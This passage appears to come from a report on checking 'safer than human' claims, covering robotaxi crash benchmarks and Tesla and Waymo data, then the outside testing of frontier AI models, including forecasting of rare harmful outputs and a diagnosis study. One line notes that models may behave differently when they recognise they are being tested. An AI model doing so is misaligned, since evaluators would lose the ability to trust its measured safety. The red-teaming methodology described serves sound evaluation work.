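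Several choices together can change a result far more than any one of them. The table below starts with Waymo's figures to June 2026, when its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and makes the human benchmark harder to beat in each row:

| Human benchmark | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without weighting towards the streets its taxis use | 2.92 | 77% |
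| Also without the correction for unreported crashes | 1.99 | 66% |
| Also limited to sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers | 1.32 | 49% |

These figures are rough, because the street weighting dates from 2024 and Goodall's estimate may not hold for injuries. The second and third rows also leave out adjustments that are probably right. Even by the benchmark in the last row, Waymo's cars have about half as many injury crashes as people, so the choice of benchmark changes the size of Waymo's advantage but doesn't eliminate it. The choice could reverse a smaller advantage. If another company's cars had 60% fewer injury crashes than people by Waymo's method, they would have 14% more by the benchmark in the last row.

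### Three standards for "safer than human"

Whether to compare a system with average drivers or good ones depends on what the public is entitled to expect. A company whose cars crash less often than average drivers can say that replacing typical drivers with its cars would reduce crashes, if people travelled as much as before. Outsiders can test that claim with crash counts and mileage from matched places. Teoh and colleagues defend the average as a quick and simple benchmark, though they add that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects to that standard in its title.

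Surveys suggest that many people want self-driving cars to be safer than the average human driver. In one that Goodall reviews, 499 residents of Tianjin, China, gave answers implying that they would tolerate self-driving cars if these were 75% to 80% safer than human drivers. The American crash rates that the researchers gave them were about a quarter of the real ones, which may have affected the answers. In another, most of the 504 participants wanted a car as safe as the top 5% of drivers. That standard would be hard to test, because many people never crash, and a car required to match the top 1% might never be allowed to crash.

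Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a different standard. The government's safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". An early draft of the UN regulation used nearly the same words. Testing a system against this standard with crash rates would require data on how people were driving both when they crashed and when they did not. Police records cover only the crashes, and Goodall's estimate is based on only 905 crashes.

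A stricter benchmark also requires more miles. By the calculations in Scanlon and colleagues' 2023 paper, a fleet with half the average rate of serious-injury crashes would need about 240 million miles for an 80% chance of showing it was safer than average. If careful drivers have a third fewer such crashes than average, the fleet's rate would be 75% of theirs, and it would need about 1.6 billion miles to show it was safer than them.

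Instead of waiting for those miles to accumulate, regulators can simulate a careful driver in the same dangerous situations as the car. The result depends on whether the simulated driver behaves as a careful person would. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested such models in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* and concluded that they need substantial improvement before regulations rely on them. The models need to be checked in each type of situation, such as another car cutting in, and against real near-crashes in which the driver avoided a collision.

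Koopman has proposed applying a similar standard to individual crashes. A court would ask whether an attentive, unimpaired driver could have avoided the collision, and the company would be liable if its car did worse. This test needs no crash rate or mileage, but it needs detailed evidence about each crash, and the company holds most of that evidence. The test also can't show how often such crashes happen.

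A third standard is that the system must be no worse than human drivers for any group of road users. An average can hide harm to a small group, because a large fall in collisions between cars can outweigh a rise in injuries to cyclists. Testing for this standard requires separate crash counts for each group, from both robotaxis and human drivers. For some groups, the figures for human drivers don't exist. IIHS found ten crashes between automated cars and people on e-scooters or similar devices, but left them out of its comparison because police data don't identify such devices.

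Small groups also produce too few crashes for a useful comparison. Human drivers would have had about 65 injury crashes with cyclists over Waymo's mileage, which is enough. For a group with fewer than three expected crashes, even if the cars had none, the data could not show with 95% confidence that they were no worse than people. Testing many groups makes a false alarm more likely. If a fleet were exactly as safe as people for each of 20 groups, and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 64% chance that at least one group appeared to be worse off. A workable rule would name a few groups in advance and state the largest increase in risk that the data need not rule out.

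### The RAVE checklist

Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *RAVE Checklist*, set out 15 recommendations for anyone comparing driverless cars with people. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. In shortened form, the recommendations are:

- **Quality:** match the crashes and the mileage on both sides; aim for accuracy, but where doubt remains, underestimate the system's safety; prefer outcomes that can be measured directly; adjust the data where direct measures fall short; and state the uncertainty.
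- **Transparency:** cite all data sources; describe the make-up of both datasets; describe the fleet and its operating conditions; document every step of the analysis; and admit its limitations.
- **Interpretation:** build on earlier research and justify the scope; ask a specific question; draw only conclusions that the study design supports; be careful about applying results for minor crashes to severe ones; and express rates as incidents per unit of exposure.

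Kusano and colleagues' study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles illustrates the advice to underestimate safety. They counted a Waymo crash as police-reported if the federal form recorded a police investigation or recorded that it was unknown whether there was one. Some of those crashes probably never entered police records, so the study's estimate of a 55% reduction in police-reported crashes is more likely to be too low than too high.

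Seven of the checklist's 15 authors worked for companies developing self-driving vehicles, including Waymo and Cruise. Others came from universities, insurers and IIHS. The checklist gives readers questions to ask of any study. By design, it does not prescribe data or a method, so even its own authors can differ as widely as Waymo and IIHS do over San Francisco's injury crashes.

A company that can choose among many defensible benchmarks could try several and publish the most flattering. In *Building Scientific Consensus*, Waymo's researchers suggest that, before the cars have driven many miles, developers and evaluators publish their benchmarks, the outcomes they will count and the mileage at which they expect a clear result. Outsiders could then criticise the method before anyone knew whom it favoured. According to the same paper, the International Organization for Standardization has begun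 work on a standard for these comparisons, and that work was still preliminary in December 2025.

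## What outsiders can infer when mileage or crash details are withheld

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with a safety monitor on board who could stop the car. By February 2026 it had reported 14 crashes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Tesla had redacted the description of every crash. Outsiders could see each car's speed, what it hit and how badly anyone was hurt, but not how the crash happened. They also had no reliable figure for how far the cars had driven.

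### One crash every 57,000 miles

The best-known estimate of the crash rate comes from *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month* (2026), an article on the electric-vehicle news site Electrek. Tesla's earnings report for the last quarter of 2025 showed roughly 700,000 paid miles through November. Electrek extrapolated that to 800,000 miles by mid-January and divided by 14 crashes, which gives one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla says the average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, so Electrek concluded that the robotaxis crashed nearly four times as often as people. Grzelewski's *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (2026) repeated the estimate in Fortune.

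With a count of 14, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying average runs from 7.7 to 23.5 crashes. If the mileage is right, that puts the true rate between one crash per 34,000 miles and one per 105,000 miles. Even the lower rate is far more frequent than one crash per 229,000 miles, so chance alone can't explain the gap.

The mileage is much less certain. A few weeks earlier, Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* had put the total through November at 500,000 miles, based on a chart in the same earnings report. Tesla had announced 250,000 miles from late June to early November, according to Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi had 3 more crashes, now 7 total*. To reach 700,000 by the end of November, the fleet would have had to drive nearly twice as far in a month as in its first four months, so the figures probably don't all cover the same cars.

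If the 700,000 miles are all paid miles, they also leave out driving without passengers, even though some of the 14 crashes involved empty cars. Waymo's cars in California drive about half their miles empty. If Tesla's did too, the true total would be 1.6 million miles.

The table shows how many times as often Tesla's robotaxis crashed as three benchmarks, under different guesses about mileage:

| Miles by mid-January | Miles per crash (95% interval) | Tesla's minor collisions (one per 229,000 miles) | Police-reported crashes (one per 303,000) | Waymo's reported crashes (one per 98,000) |
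|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375,000 (Tesla's early-November figure, continued at the same pace) | 27,000 (16,000–49,000) | 8.5 | 11.3 | 3.7 |
| 600,000 (500,000 through November, plus 100,000) | 43,000 (26,000–78,000) | 5.3 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| 800,000 (Electrek's estimate) | 57,000 (34,000–105,000) | 4.0 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.6 million (the same, plus as many empty miles) | 114,000 (68,000–209,000) | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

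The right way to compare a single fleet with human drivers is by miles per crashed vehicle, which for human drivers was about 303,000 in 2022. Electrek instead used miles per crash, with a figure of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, and concluded that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about eight times as often as people.

Waymo's figure, from the website EV Powered, is the closest match because both companies report under the same federal order and must include contacts that people would never report to the police. By that benchmark, Tesla's robotaxis look anywhere from 3.7 times worse to slightly better, depending on the mileage. The comparison is also biased in Tesla's favor, because its monitors could prevent crashes and because companies had to report more of their minor crashes until June 2025, the period that much of Waymo's record covers.

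### What the crash descriptions changed

In May 2026 Tesla lifted the redactions on all 17 robotaxi crashes it had reported up to March. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarises each one:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit a Tesla that was stopped or creeping forward | 7 |
| A reversing car hit a Tesla in a parking lot | 1 |
| A dog ran into a Tesla | 1 |
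| The Tesla touched an object under software control (a chain, a trailer hitch, a parked tow truck, a pole and two kerbs) | 6 |
| A remote operator drove the Tesla into a fence or a construction barricade | 2 |

Some of the crashes were less serious than they had looked in the redacted entries. In one, which Electrek had earlier described as a robotaxi that "hit a cyclist", a pedicab clipped the mirror of a Tesla waiting at a red light. In another, described as a collision with a "fixed object" at 17 mph, a punctured tyre touched a kerb as the car pulled over.

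The crash descriptions also weaken the comparison with the human rate of one minor collision every 229,000 miles. Nine of the original 14 crashes were almost certainly too light to meet Tesla's 8 km/h threshold for a minor collision, including three scraped mirrors and two reversing contacts at 1 and 2 mph. If the other five all qualified, the robotaxis had one such collision every 160,000 miles by Electrek's mileage, or 1.4 times the human rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 69,000 to 493,000 miles, so we can't tell from these data whether the robotaxis had minor collisions more or less often than people.

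Tesla first reported a July 2025 crash as property damage only, then changed the report in December to say that someone had needed hospital treatment. An SUV had rear-ended the Tesla, and the safety monitor later reported pain.

In the two crashes with remote operators, the car had stopped and the monitor had asked for help. A passenger would want such crashes in the total, but an analyst studying the software would want them listed separately. Motorhead has since counted five crashes under remote operators. Tesla told NHTSA that its automated system was engaged in all five, and in two of the reports it left the remote operator out of the driver field, so outsiders could learn who was driving only from the crash descriptions.

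### Tesla's driverless miles

Tesla started removing the safety monitors on 22 January 2026. In July it told investors that its unsupervised cars had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Motorhead counted three driverless crashes a month from May to July in the federal reports, so there had been six by the end of June. Tesla may have considered none of them notable, but an outsider can't test a claim that depends on a word as vague as "notable".

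Through September, the driverless cars had 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles, or about one every 83,000 miles. The 95% confidence interval is 56,000 to 130,000 miles per crash, which includes Waymo's figure of 98,000.

Robotaxi crashes seem to have grown more slowly than mileage, although Motorhead says the opposite, pointing to nine crashes in August and six in September. The cars had between six and nine crashes in their first 380,000 miles, or one every 63,000 miles at best. They had between 15 and 18 in the next 1.6 million, or one every 89,000 at worst. The improvement could be chance, but there is no sign that the crash rate rose.

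Outsiders can now also read the details of new robotaxi crashes. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes contacts as light as 0.4 mph and one crash at 53 mph for which Tesla listed the injuries as unknown. Loynds adds that every remote takeover in the reports ended in a collision, but this is because a takeover that goes well produces no crash report. To judge the remote operators, outsiders would need to know the total number of takeovers.

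### Comparing the mix of crashes

Many operators publish no mileage, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, by Doyeon Jang, examines what kinds of crashes automated cars have instead of how often they crash. Jang started with 3,773 federal filings from all reporting companies and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and events that weren't crashes, which left 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026. Jang then used a language model to sort the crashes into 11 types, such as rear-end and single-vehicle, based on the narratives in the filings.

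The human data came from a national sample of police-reported crashes that ends in 2024, so Jang had 828 incidents to compare, 576 of them in cars with no driver on board. To exclude minor bumps, Jang tried five definitions of a crash serious enough to include and accepted only differences that held under all five.

Two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of crashes with human drivers. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the driverless share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, it was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

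These results can't show whether driverless cars crash less often than people. In an invented example, human drivers have 10 crashes per million miles, 3 of them single-vehicle. A robotaxi fleet also has 3 single-vehicle crashes per million miles, but other drivers run into it so often that it has 20 crashes in all. Single-vehicle crashes make up 30% of the human total and 15% of the fleet's, although the fleet has them at the same rate and crashes twice as often overall.

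Outsiders can still use the mix of crash types to decide which claims to question. If a company says its cars are safer at intersections, but intersection crashes make up an unusually large share of its total, the company should explain why.

Jang's sample also reflects Waymo more than the industry as a whole, because Waymo had 79% of the driverless crashes. Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst could easily exclude nearly every company but Waymo by selecting only "None", which finds 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

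### Who strikes whom

Jang also used rear-end crashes as a stand-in for distance driven, a method called quasi-induced exposure. If a fleet drives twice as far, others should run into it about twice as often. Suppose a fleet strikes other vehicles *a* times per mile and others strike it *b* times per mile:

striking crashes / struck crashes = (*a* × miles) / (*b* × miles) = *a* / *b*

Outsiders can divide the number of rear-end crashes in which a company's cars struck another vehicle by the number in which they were struck. Both counts cover the same miles, so the mileage cancels and the company doesn't have to disclose it. For human drivers as a whole the ratio is 1, because each rear-end crash between two cars has one striking vehicle and one struck.

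Jang found that driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle rear-ended them, a ratio of 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). Without Waymo's cars the ratio was 0.143, but the interval was much wider, from 0 to 0.45.

The method assumes that how often a car is struck depends only on how much it drives. If driverless cars brake so abruptly that others hit them twice as often per mile as they hit human-driven cars, the corrected ratio would be 0.24. Others would have to hit them about eight times as often to explain the whole difference from human drivers.

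Jang looked for signs of unusual stopping and found none in rear-end crashes, where 52% of driverless cars were stationary at impact, compared with 65% of human-driven ones. This is weak evidence that driverless cars don't brake abruptly, because a car hit while still braking is not stationary.

The IIHS study provides a better check. In it, Waymo's cars struck others from behind at 9% of the human rate and were struck from behind at 60% of the human rate. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.15, close to Jang's result. The study also suggests that other drivers hit Waymo's cars less often than Jang's method assumes, so the ratio may understate Waymo's advantage. But the IIHS figures depend on Waymo's own mileage, which Jang's method was meant to do without.

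### Errors in sorting the crashes

The language model's crash types matched the tick-box fields on the federal form only 74% of the time. It correctly classified all 59 single-vehicle crashes that the form could identify, but wrongly classified about 11 other crashes as single-vehicle. These extra crashes made single-vehicle crashes look more common among automated cars than they were, so correcting the error strengthens Jang's finding.

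The finding about turns is less certain because the form doesn't record which way each vehicle was heading. Jang tested it by counting every crash with another vehicle in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. The driverless share was still lower than the human share in most versions of the comparison, but it was higher when Jang reweighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which driverless cars operate.

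The companies' narratives also omit details recorded elsewhere on the form. The model classified 20 of the 112 crashes with a recorded airbag deployment as too minor to report to the police, because the narratives never mentioned the airbag. Neutral changes to the text, such as renaming the company, changed the model's classification in about 18% of cases. Jang avoided these problems for the rear-end ratio by using the recorded points of contact.

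### Empty cars and injuries

Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. About half of the driverless cars had nobody inside to injure, so a company can't use this difference alone to show that its cars have gentler crashes.

The federal form has no field for the number of people in the car. Jang found the answer in a question about seat belts, which companies can answer with "No Passenger In Vehicle":

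| Group | Crashes | Share with an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless, empty | 87 | 13.8% |
| Driverless, occupied | 80 | 43.8% |
| All driverless | 167 | 28.1% |
| Human drivers | 103,096 | 65.6% |

The gap between all driverless cars and human drivers is 37.5 percentage points. Counting only occupied driverless cars shrinks it to 21.8 points, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference. This comparison still isn't quite fair, because trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

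Driving with no one inside prevents some injuries, so an operator can fairly include that benefit in its overall safety record. But people deciding whether to ride need the figure for occupied cars.

### Evidence that companies do not control

All of these methods rely on reports that the companies wrote. Police, insurers, public agencies and bystanders keep separate records, which outsiders can use to fill gaps or catch omissions.

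Tesla still redacts its crash reports on Autopilot and FSD. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had blacked out 99.9% of the narratives in nearly 4,000 reports. The city, month, vehicle, type of road, speed and time remain visible. Lambert converts the time to the local time zone, then looks for a fatal crash that police recorded in the same city at the same time, with the same kind of car. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report that by November journalists had identified three more fatal crashes in which Tesla had reported that Autopilot or FSD was on.

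Such a match gives outsiders the police account of a crash that Tesla has not described. Because of the 30-second reporting window, the match does not show that the software caused the crash, or even that it was still on at impact. Matching works only for crashes that were covered in the news.

Outsiders still need the company's mileage to turn insurance claims into a rate. They can use public-records requests to get documents that an agency holds, but not logs that the company never gave to the government. These requests are sometimes slow, as in the lawsuit over Tesla's Autosteer data.

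Police and fire departments also know about incidents that don't involve a crash. In the June 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office, the senators cited a news report that five Waymos had blocked emergency crews during a shooting. The SGO doesn't require companies to report such incidents, so dispatch records may be the best evidence outside the company.

Anyone with a camera can contribute evidence. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes a petition that alleges Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones and includes three links to video. NHTSA opened a review in October to decide whether to grant the petition. People tend to post videos when something goes wrong, so a few clips can show that a fault exists but not how common it is. Footage from cameras that film routinely is better evidence of frequency.

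### School buses in Austin

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. After a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo passing such a bus, Austin's school district checked the footage from its own buses. School Transportation News reports that all 519 have cameras. The district's bus drivers had not reported any Waymos, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, so without the cameras the district might never have known that Waymos were passing its buses.

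In a letter to Waymo on 20 November 2025, Austin ISD (2025) counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district in writing that software updates were in place. In one of them, a Waymo drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

Those five violations are enough to test Waymo's assurance. At the earlier rate, the district could have expected about three violations in the 15 days after Waymo's letter. If the updates had cut that rate by 90%, the chance of five or more in that period would have been far below one in 10,000.

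Waymo told NHTSA that it finished updating the affected cars on 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars with the old software. In December Waymo announced a recall, said its recent fixes were sufficient and refused the district's request to keep its cars off the road around school hours, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By late January the district had recorded 23 violations, some of them after the recall, Education Week (2026) reports. Four more in roughly six weeks of classes was a slower pace than before, which fits Waymo's claim of "material improvement", but the violations had not stopped.

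On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo reported completing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The later period may have been longer and included more Waymo driving, so this doesn't prove that the fix had no effect. Outsiders can't calculate the change because the total number of incidents is not public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

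Video can show what a car did but not always why. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, examined a violation on 12 January 2026 in which a Waymo passed a school bus. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on. An outsider with only the video might have blamed the software's vision.

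Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. A crash rate would therefore not include any of the illegal passes.

The district's count can't show whether Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses more often than human drivers do. On 12 January, one Waymo and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus. A fair comparison would require the number of stopped buses that Waymos and human drivers each encountered, but stop-arm cameras capture only the vehicles that fail to stop. Austin's buses also have other external cameras. If those film the vehicles that stop, the district could count the vehicles that stopped and those that didn't in a sample of footage, then calculate violation rates for Waymos and human drivers without any data from Waymo.

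## Testing frontier AI models from outside

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT. Outsiders can test one much more easily than a robotaxi, because anyone with an account can send it prompts and read the answers. But it is much harder to turn those answers into a rate of harm and compare it with a human rate. Each of the four parts of a safer-than-human claim is harder to check for a frontier model than for a self-driving car.

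**Exposure.** Highway agencies estimate how far people drive, and Waymo publishes its mileage. Usually only the developer knows how many queries an AI model answers, and nobody knows if people can download the model and run it themselves. It is also unclear whether to count answers or conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* says that signs of risk can be spread across many messages, so a conversation can go badly even if a tester wouldn't call any single answer a failure.

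Harm from a chatbot can be harder to trace than harm from a serious car crash, which leaves wreckage and usually a police report. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may fall ill weeks later and never connect the illness to the advice.

Outsiders lack a human benchmark for chatbots because nobody counts how often friends, pharmacists or lawyers give harmful answers to the questions that people now ask chatbots. It is also unclear which people to compare the model with, since the user might otherwise have asked a professional, used a search engine or gone without advice.

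**Conditions of use.** Users adapt to the model. They ask harder questions when it handles easy ones well, and they may check its answers less as they come to trust it. People who want something dangerous can reword a request until it works. When a person decides whether to act on an answer, the harm depends partly on whether that person notices mistakes, which makes the model more like Tesla's supervised driving software than a Waymo.

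### Ten thousand prompts without a failure

Suppose a tester sends a model 10,000 prompts and gets no harmful answers. Using the zero-failure bound that Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than 3 in 10,000. That would still allow up to 300,000 failures over a billion queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, say that deployed models process billions of queries a day.

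To lower the limit to 1,000 failures per billion queries, the tester would need 3 million prompts without a failure. Software can send that many, so the number of tests is less of an obstacle than it is for cars. But a person or another model has to grade the answers. If the grader wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, 3 million answers will produce about 3,000 false alarms.

The bound also holds only if the test prompts are like a random sample of the queries the model will receive. If, for example, one real query in 1,000 comes from a person in crisis and the model answers a fifth of those badly, it will give 200,000 bad answers per billion queries. A tester who sent 10,000 exam questions and recipe requests would find none of them, and sending a million more would not help. A random sample of 10,000 real queries would include about ten from people in crisis and would have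 an 86% chance of revealing at least one bad answer.

The tester could instead write 1,000 crisis prompts, measure how often the model fails on them and multiply that rate by the share of real queries that come from people in crisis. Simulated driving tests use the same kind of weighting, and police records show how common dangerous situations are on the road. But only the developer of an AI model can see what share of its queries come from people in crisis.

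Test prompts also need to differ from each other. A tester could reach 10,000 prompts by rewording each of 100 scenarios 100 times. If rewording never changed whether the model failed, the test would give only 100 separate results, and the limit would be 3%, or 30 million failures per billion queries.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

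Jones and colleagues developed a way to get more information from a test with no failures. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply the next time. They call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. A test that records only whether one answer was harmful will usually give the same result for a prompt with a one-in-100 chance as for one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

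Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of every test prompt, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a harmful answer.
2. Select the ten prompts with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit a curve to the relation between how high a probability is and how rare such prompts are.
4. Extend the curve to prompts rarer than any in the test.

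If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, the curve is:

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* / *n*ᵏ

The test data determine *C* and *k*. In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase in *n*. It will be about 2.7 for one prompt in 10,000 and about 1.8 for one in 100,000, which is a probability of about one in 60. Testers can therefore use 1,000 prompts that would almost never work to predict that a much larger set will contain one that works fairly often.

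Jones and colleagues tested this on versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, with machine-written prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. When they forecast the most effective prompt across a range of test sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off.

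The method underestimated the risk from the most effective prompt 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the test prompts instead of focusing on the worst ones, did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer might rely on one when deciding to release a model.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and searched the answers for a keyword. They correctly forecast whether the most effective prompt would work more than half the time in 75% of cases.

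The forecasts assume that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution, so the method does not solve the problem of the recipes and exam questions. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model and that users may find new uses for it. The forecasts also assume that the curve keeps its shape as the number of prompts grows. The researchers forecast for at most about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion queries is a millionfold increase.

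Outsiders who can't see the model's word probabilities have to sample answers, and 100 answers per prompt are too few to tell a one-in-10,000 chance from zero. Eight of the ten researchers worked for Anthropic, which can see both the probabilities and its users' past prompts. The method is therefore most useful to developers and to auditors they give access to.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

Medical diagnosis is one of the few areas where researchers have given people and frontier models the same task. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, in which a language model plays a panel of doctors who debate what to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. Microsoft titled its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

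According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains how the test works. The physician or AI system starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", answers from the full case file and makes up a plausible result if the file doesn't include the test. A third model scores the final diagnosis from one to five, and a four or five counts as correct.

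Microsoft checked the models it used as gatekeeper and judge and found few errors. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. Microsoft's own physicians disagreed with the judge on five of 112 diagnoses, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict.

The choice of human benchmark matters more. Giving physicians access to references was enough to reduce MAI-DxO's advantage from nearly fourfold to 2.3-fold. The physicians were also generalists working alone, and IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that cases this hard usually go to specialists or teams. So the results support the claim that MAI-DxO diagnoses these cases better than a lone generalist, but not the claim that it does better than a hospital.

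How researchers score the answers can also change the verdict. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which models were good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at differential diagnosis, or listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors need that list to decide what to rule out first.

### What outsiders can reproduce

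Microsoft has released much of what an outsider needs to repeat the AI half of the study. Nori, Daswani and colleagues, in *SDBench*, the benchmark's website, describe the access rules:

| Material | Access |
|---|---|
| Code for the gatekeeper and judge | Public |
| NEJM cases | Licence from the journal |
| Emergency cases, from anonymised hospital records | Training, credentials and a data agreement |
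| Five made-up cases | Public, but only for trying out the software |
| Diagnostic agent | Public code for a simple baseline agent |

The website does not offer code for MAI-DxO, so an outsider would have to rebuild it from the published description. But in the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% with a simple prompt, compared with 81.9% as part of MAI-DxO. An outsider with the NEJM licence may therefore be able to check most of the claimed accuracy by testing the underlying model alone.

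Memorisation is a more serious concern, because NEJM published the cases between 2017 and 2025 and a model may have learned some of the answers in training. For the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues kept back the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them. But IT之家 reports that the best results in the *Science* study came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Newer models may have seen cases that were new in 2025, so an outsider should use cases published after the model being tested was trained.

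Repeating the human half would take more work. For the 2025 version, 21 physicians made 764 diagnoses, at an average of 11.8 minutes per diagnosis. That is about 150 hours of physicians' time, which a university could afford to pay for.

### From a wrong diagnosis to a harmed patient

Even a perfectly reproducible accuracy score is not a rate of patient harm. It has the same weakness as a count of disengagements, because the share of errors that would hurt someone is unknown. The first row below comes from the NEJM cases, and the second is invented:

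| Per 100 hard cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | 17 | 64 |
| Share that harm the patient | 50% | 10% |
| Patients harmed | 8.5 | 6.4 |

In this example, the physicians make nearly four times as many errors as MAI-DxO but harm fewer people. This could happen if physicians knew when they were unsure and referred those patients to a specialist, while the system's errors led straight to the wrong treatment. MAI-DxO's errors could just as easily be less likely to cause harm than the physicians' errors, but a test that ends with the diagnosis can't show which is true.

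The NEJM cases also include no healthy people, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses a disease in someone who doesn't have one. Suppose 1,000 people visit a clinic and ten are seriously ill. A system that scored 83% on the NEJM cases could still wrongly diagnose serious illness in 5% of the other 990. That would alarm about 50 people and perhaps lead to risky tests or treatment.

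Some researchers have used records closer to ordinary practice. R&D World describes a study that gave OpenAI's o1 model information from real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in the order staff had received it. Using the information available at check-in, o1 gave an exact or close diagnosis 67% of the time and did better than two physicians with the same cases. The study still measured only diagnoses.

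Microsoft plans a study with patients at the same hospital, in which researchers will compare MAI-DxO's assessments with physicians' own to see how the system performs with real patients. To measure harm, researchers would also need to randomly assign patients to care with or without the system and track their outcomes. If misdiagnosis seriously harmed 1% of patients in ordinary care and the system halved that rate, a trial with about 3,700 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. Such a trial would be expensive, but it would take far less time than driving the billions of miles needed to compare road deaths.

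### Reporting how people did on the same test

Readers could see how much references helped the physicians because Microsoft reported the conditions of the human test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, makes such details a requirement for any human baseline, meaning people's scores on the same test. Developers should state:

- how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them
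- the conditions of the test, including any resources people could use
- the human scores, and any differences between the human test and the model's

A developer without a human baseline should explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or impractical, and give another reference point, such as expert judgement.

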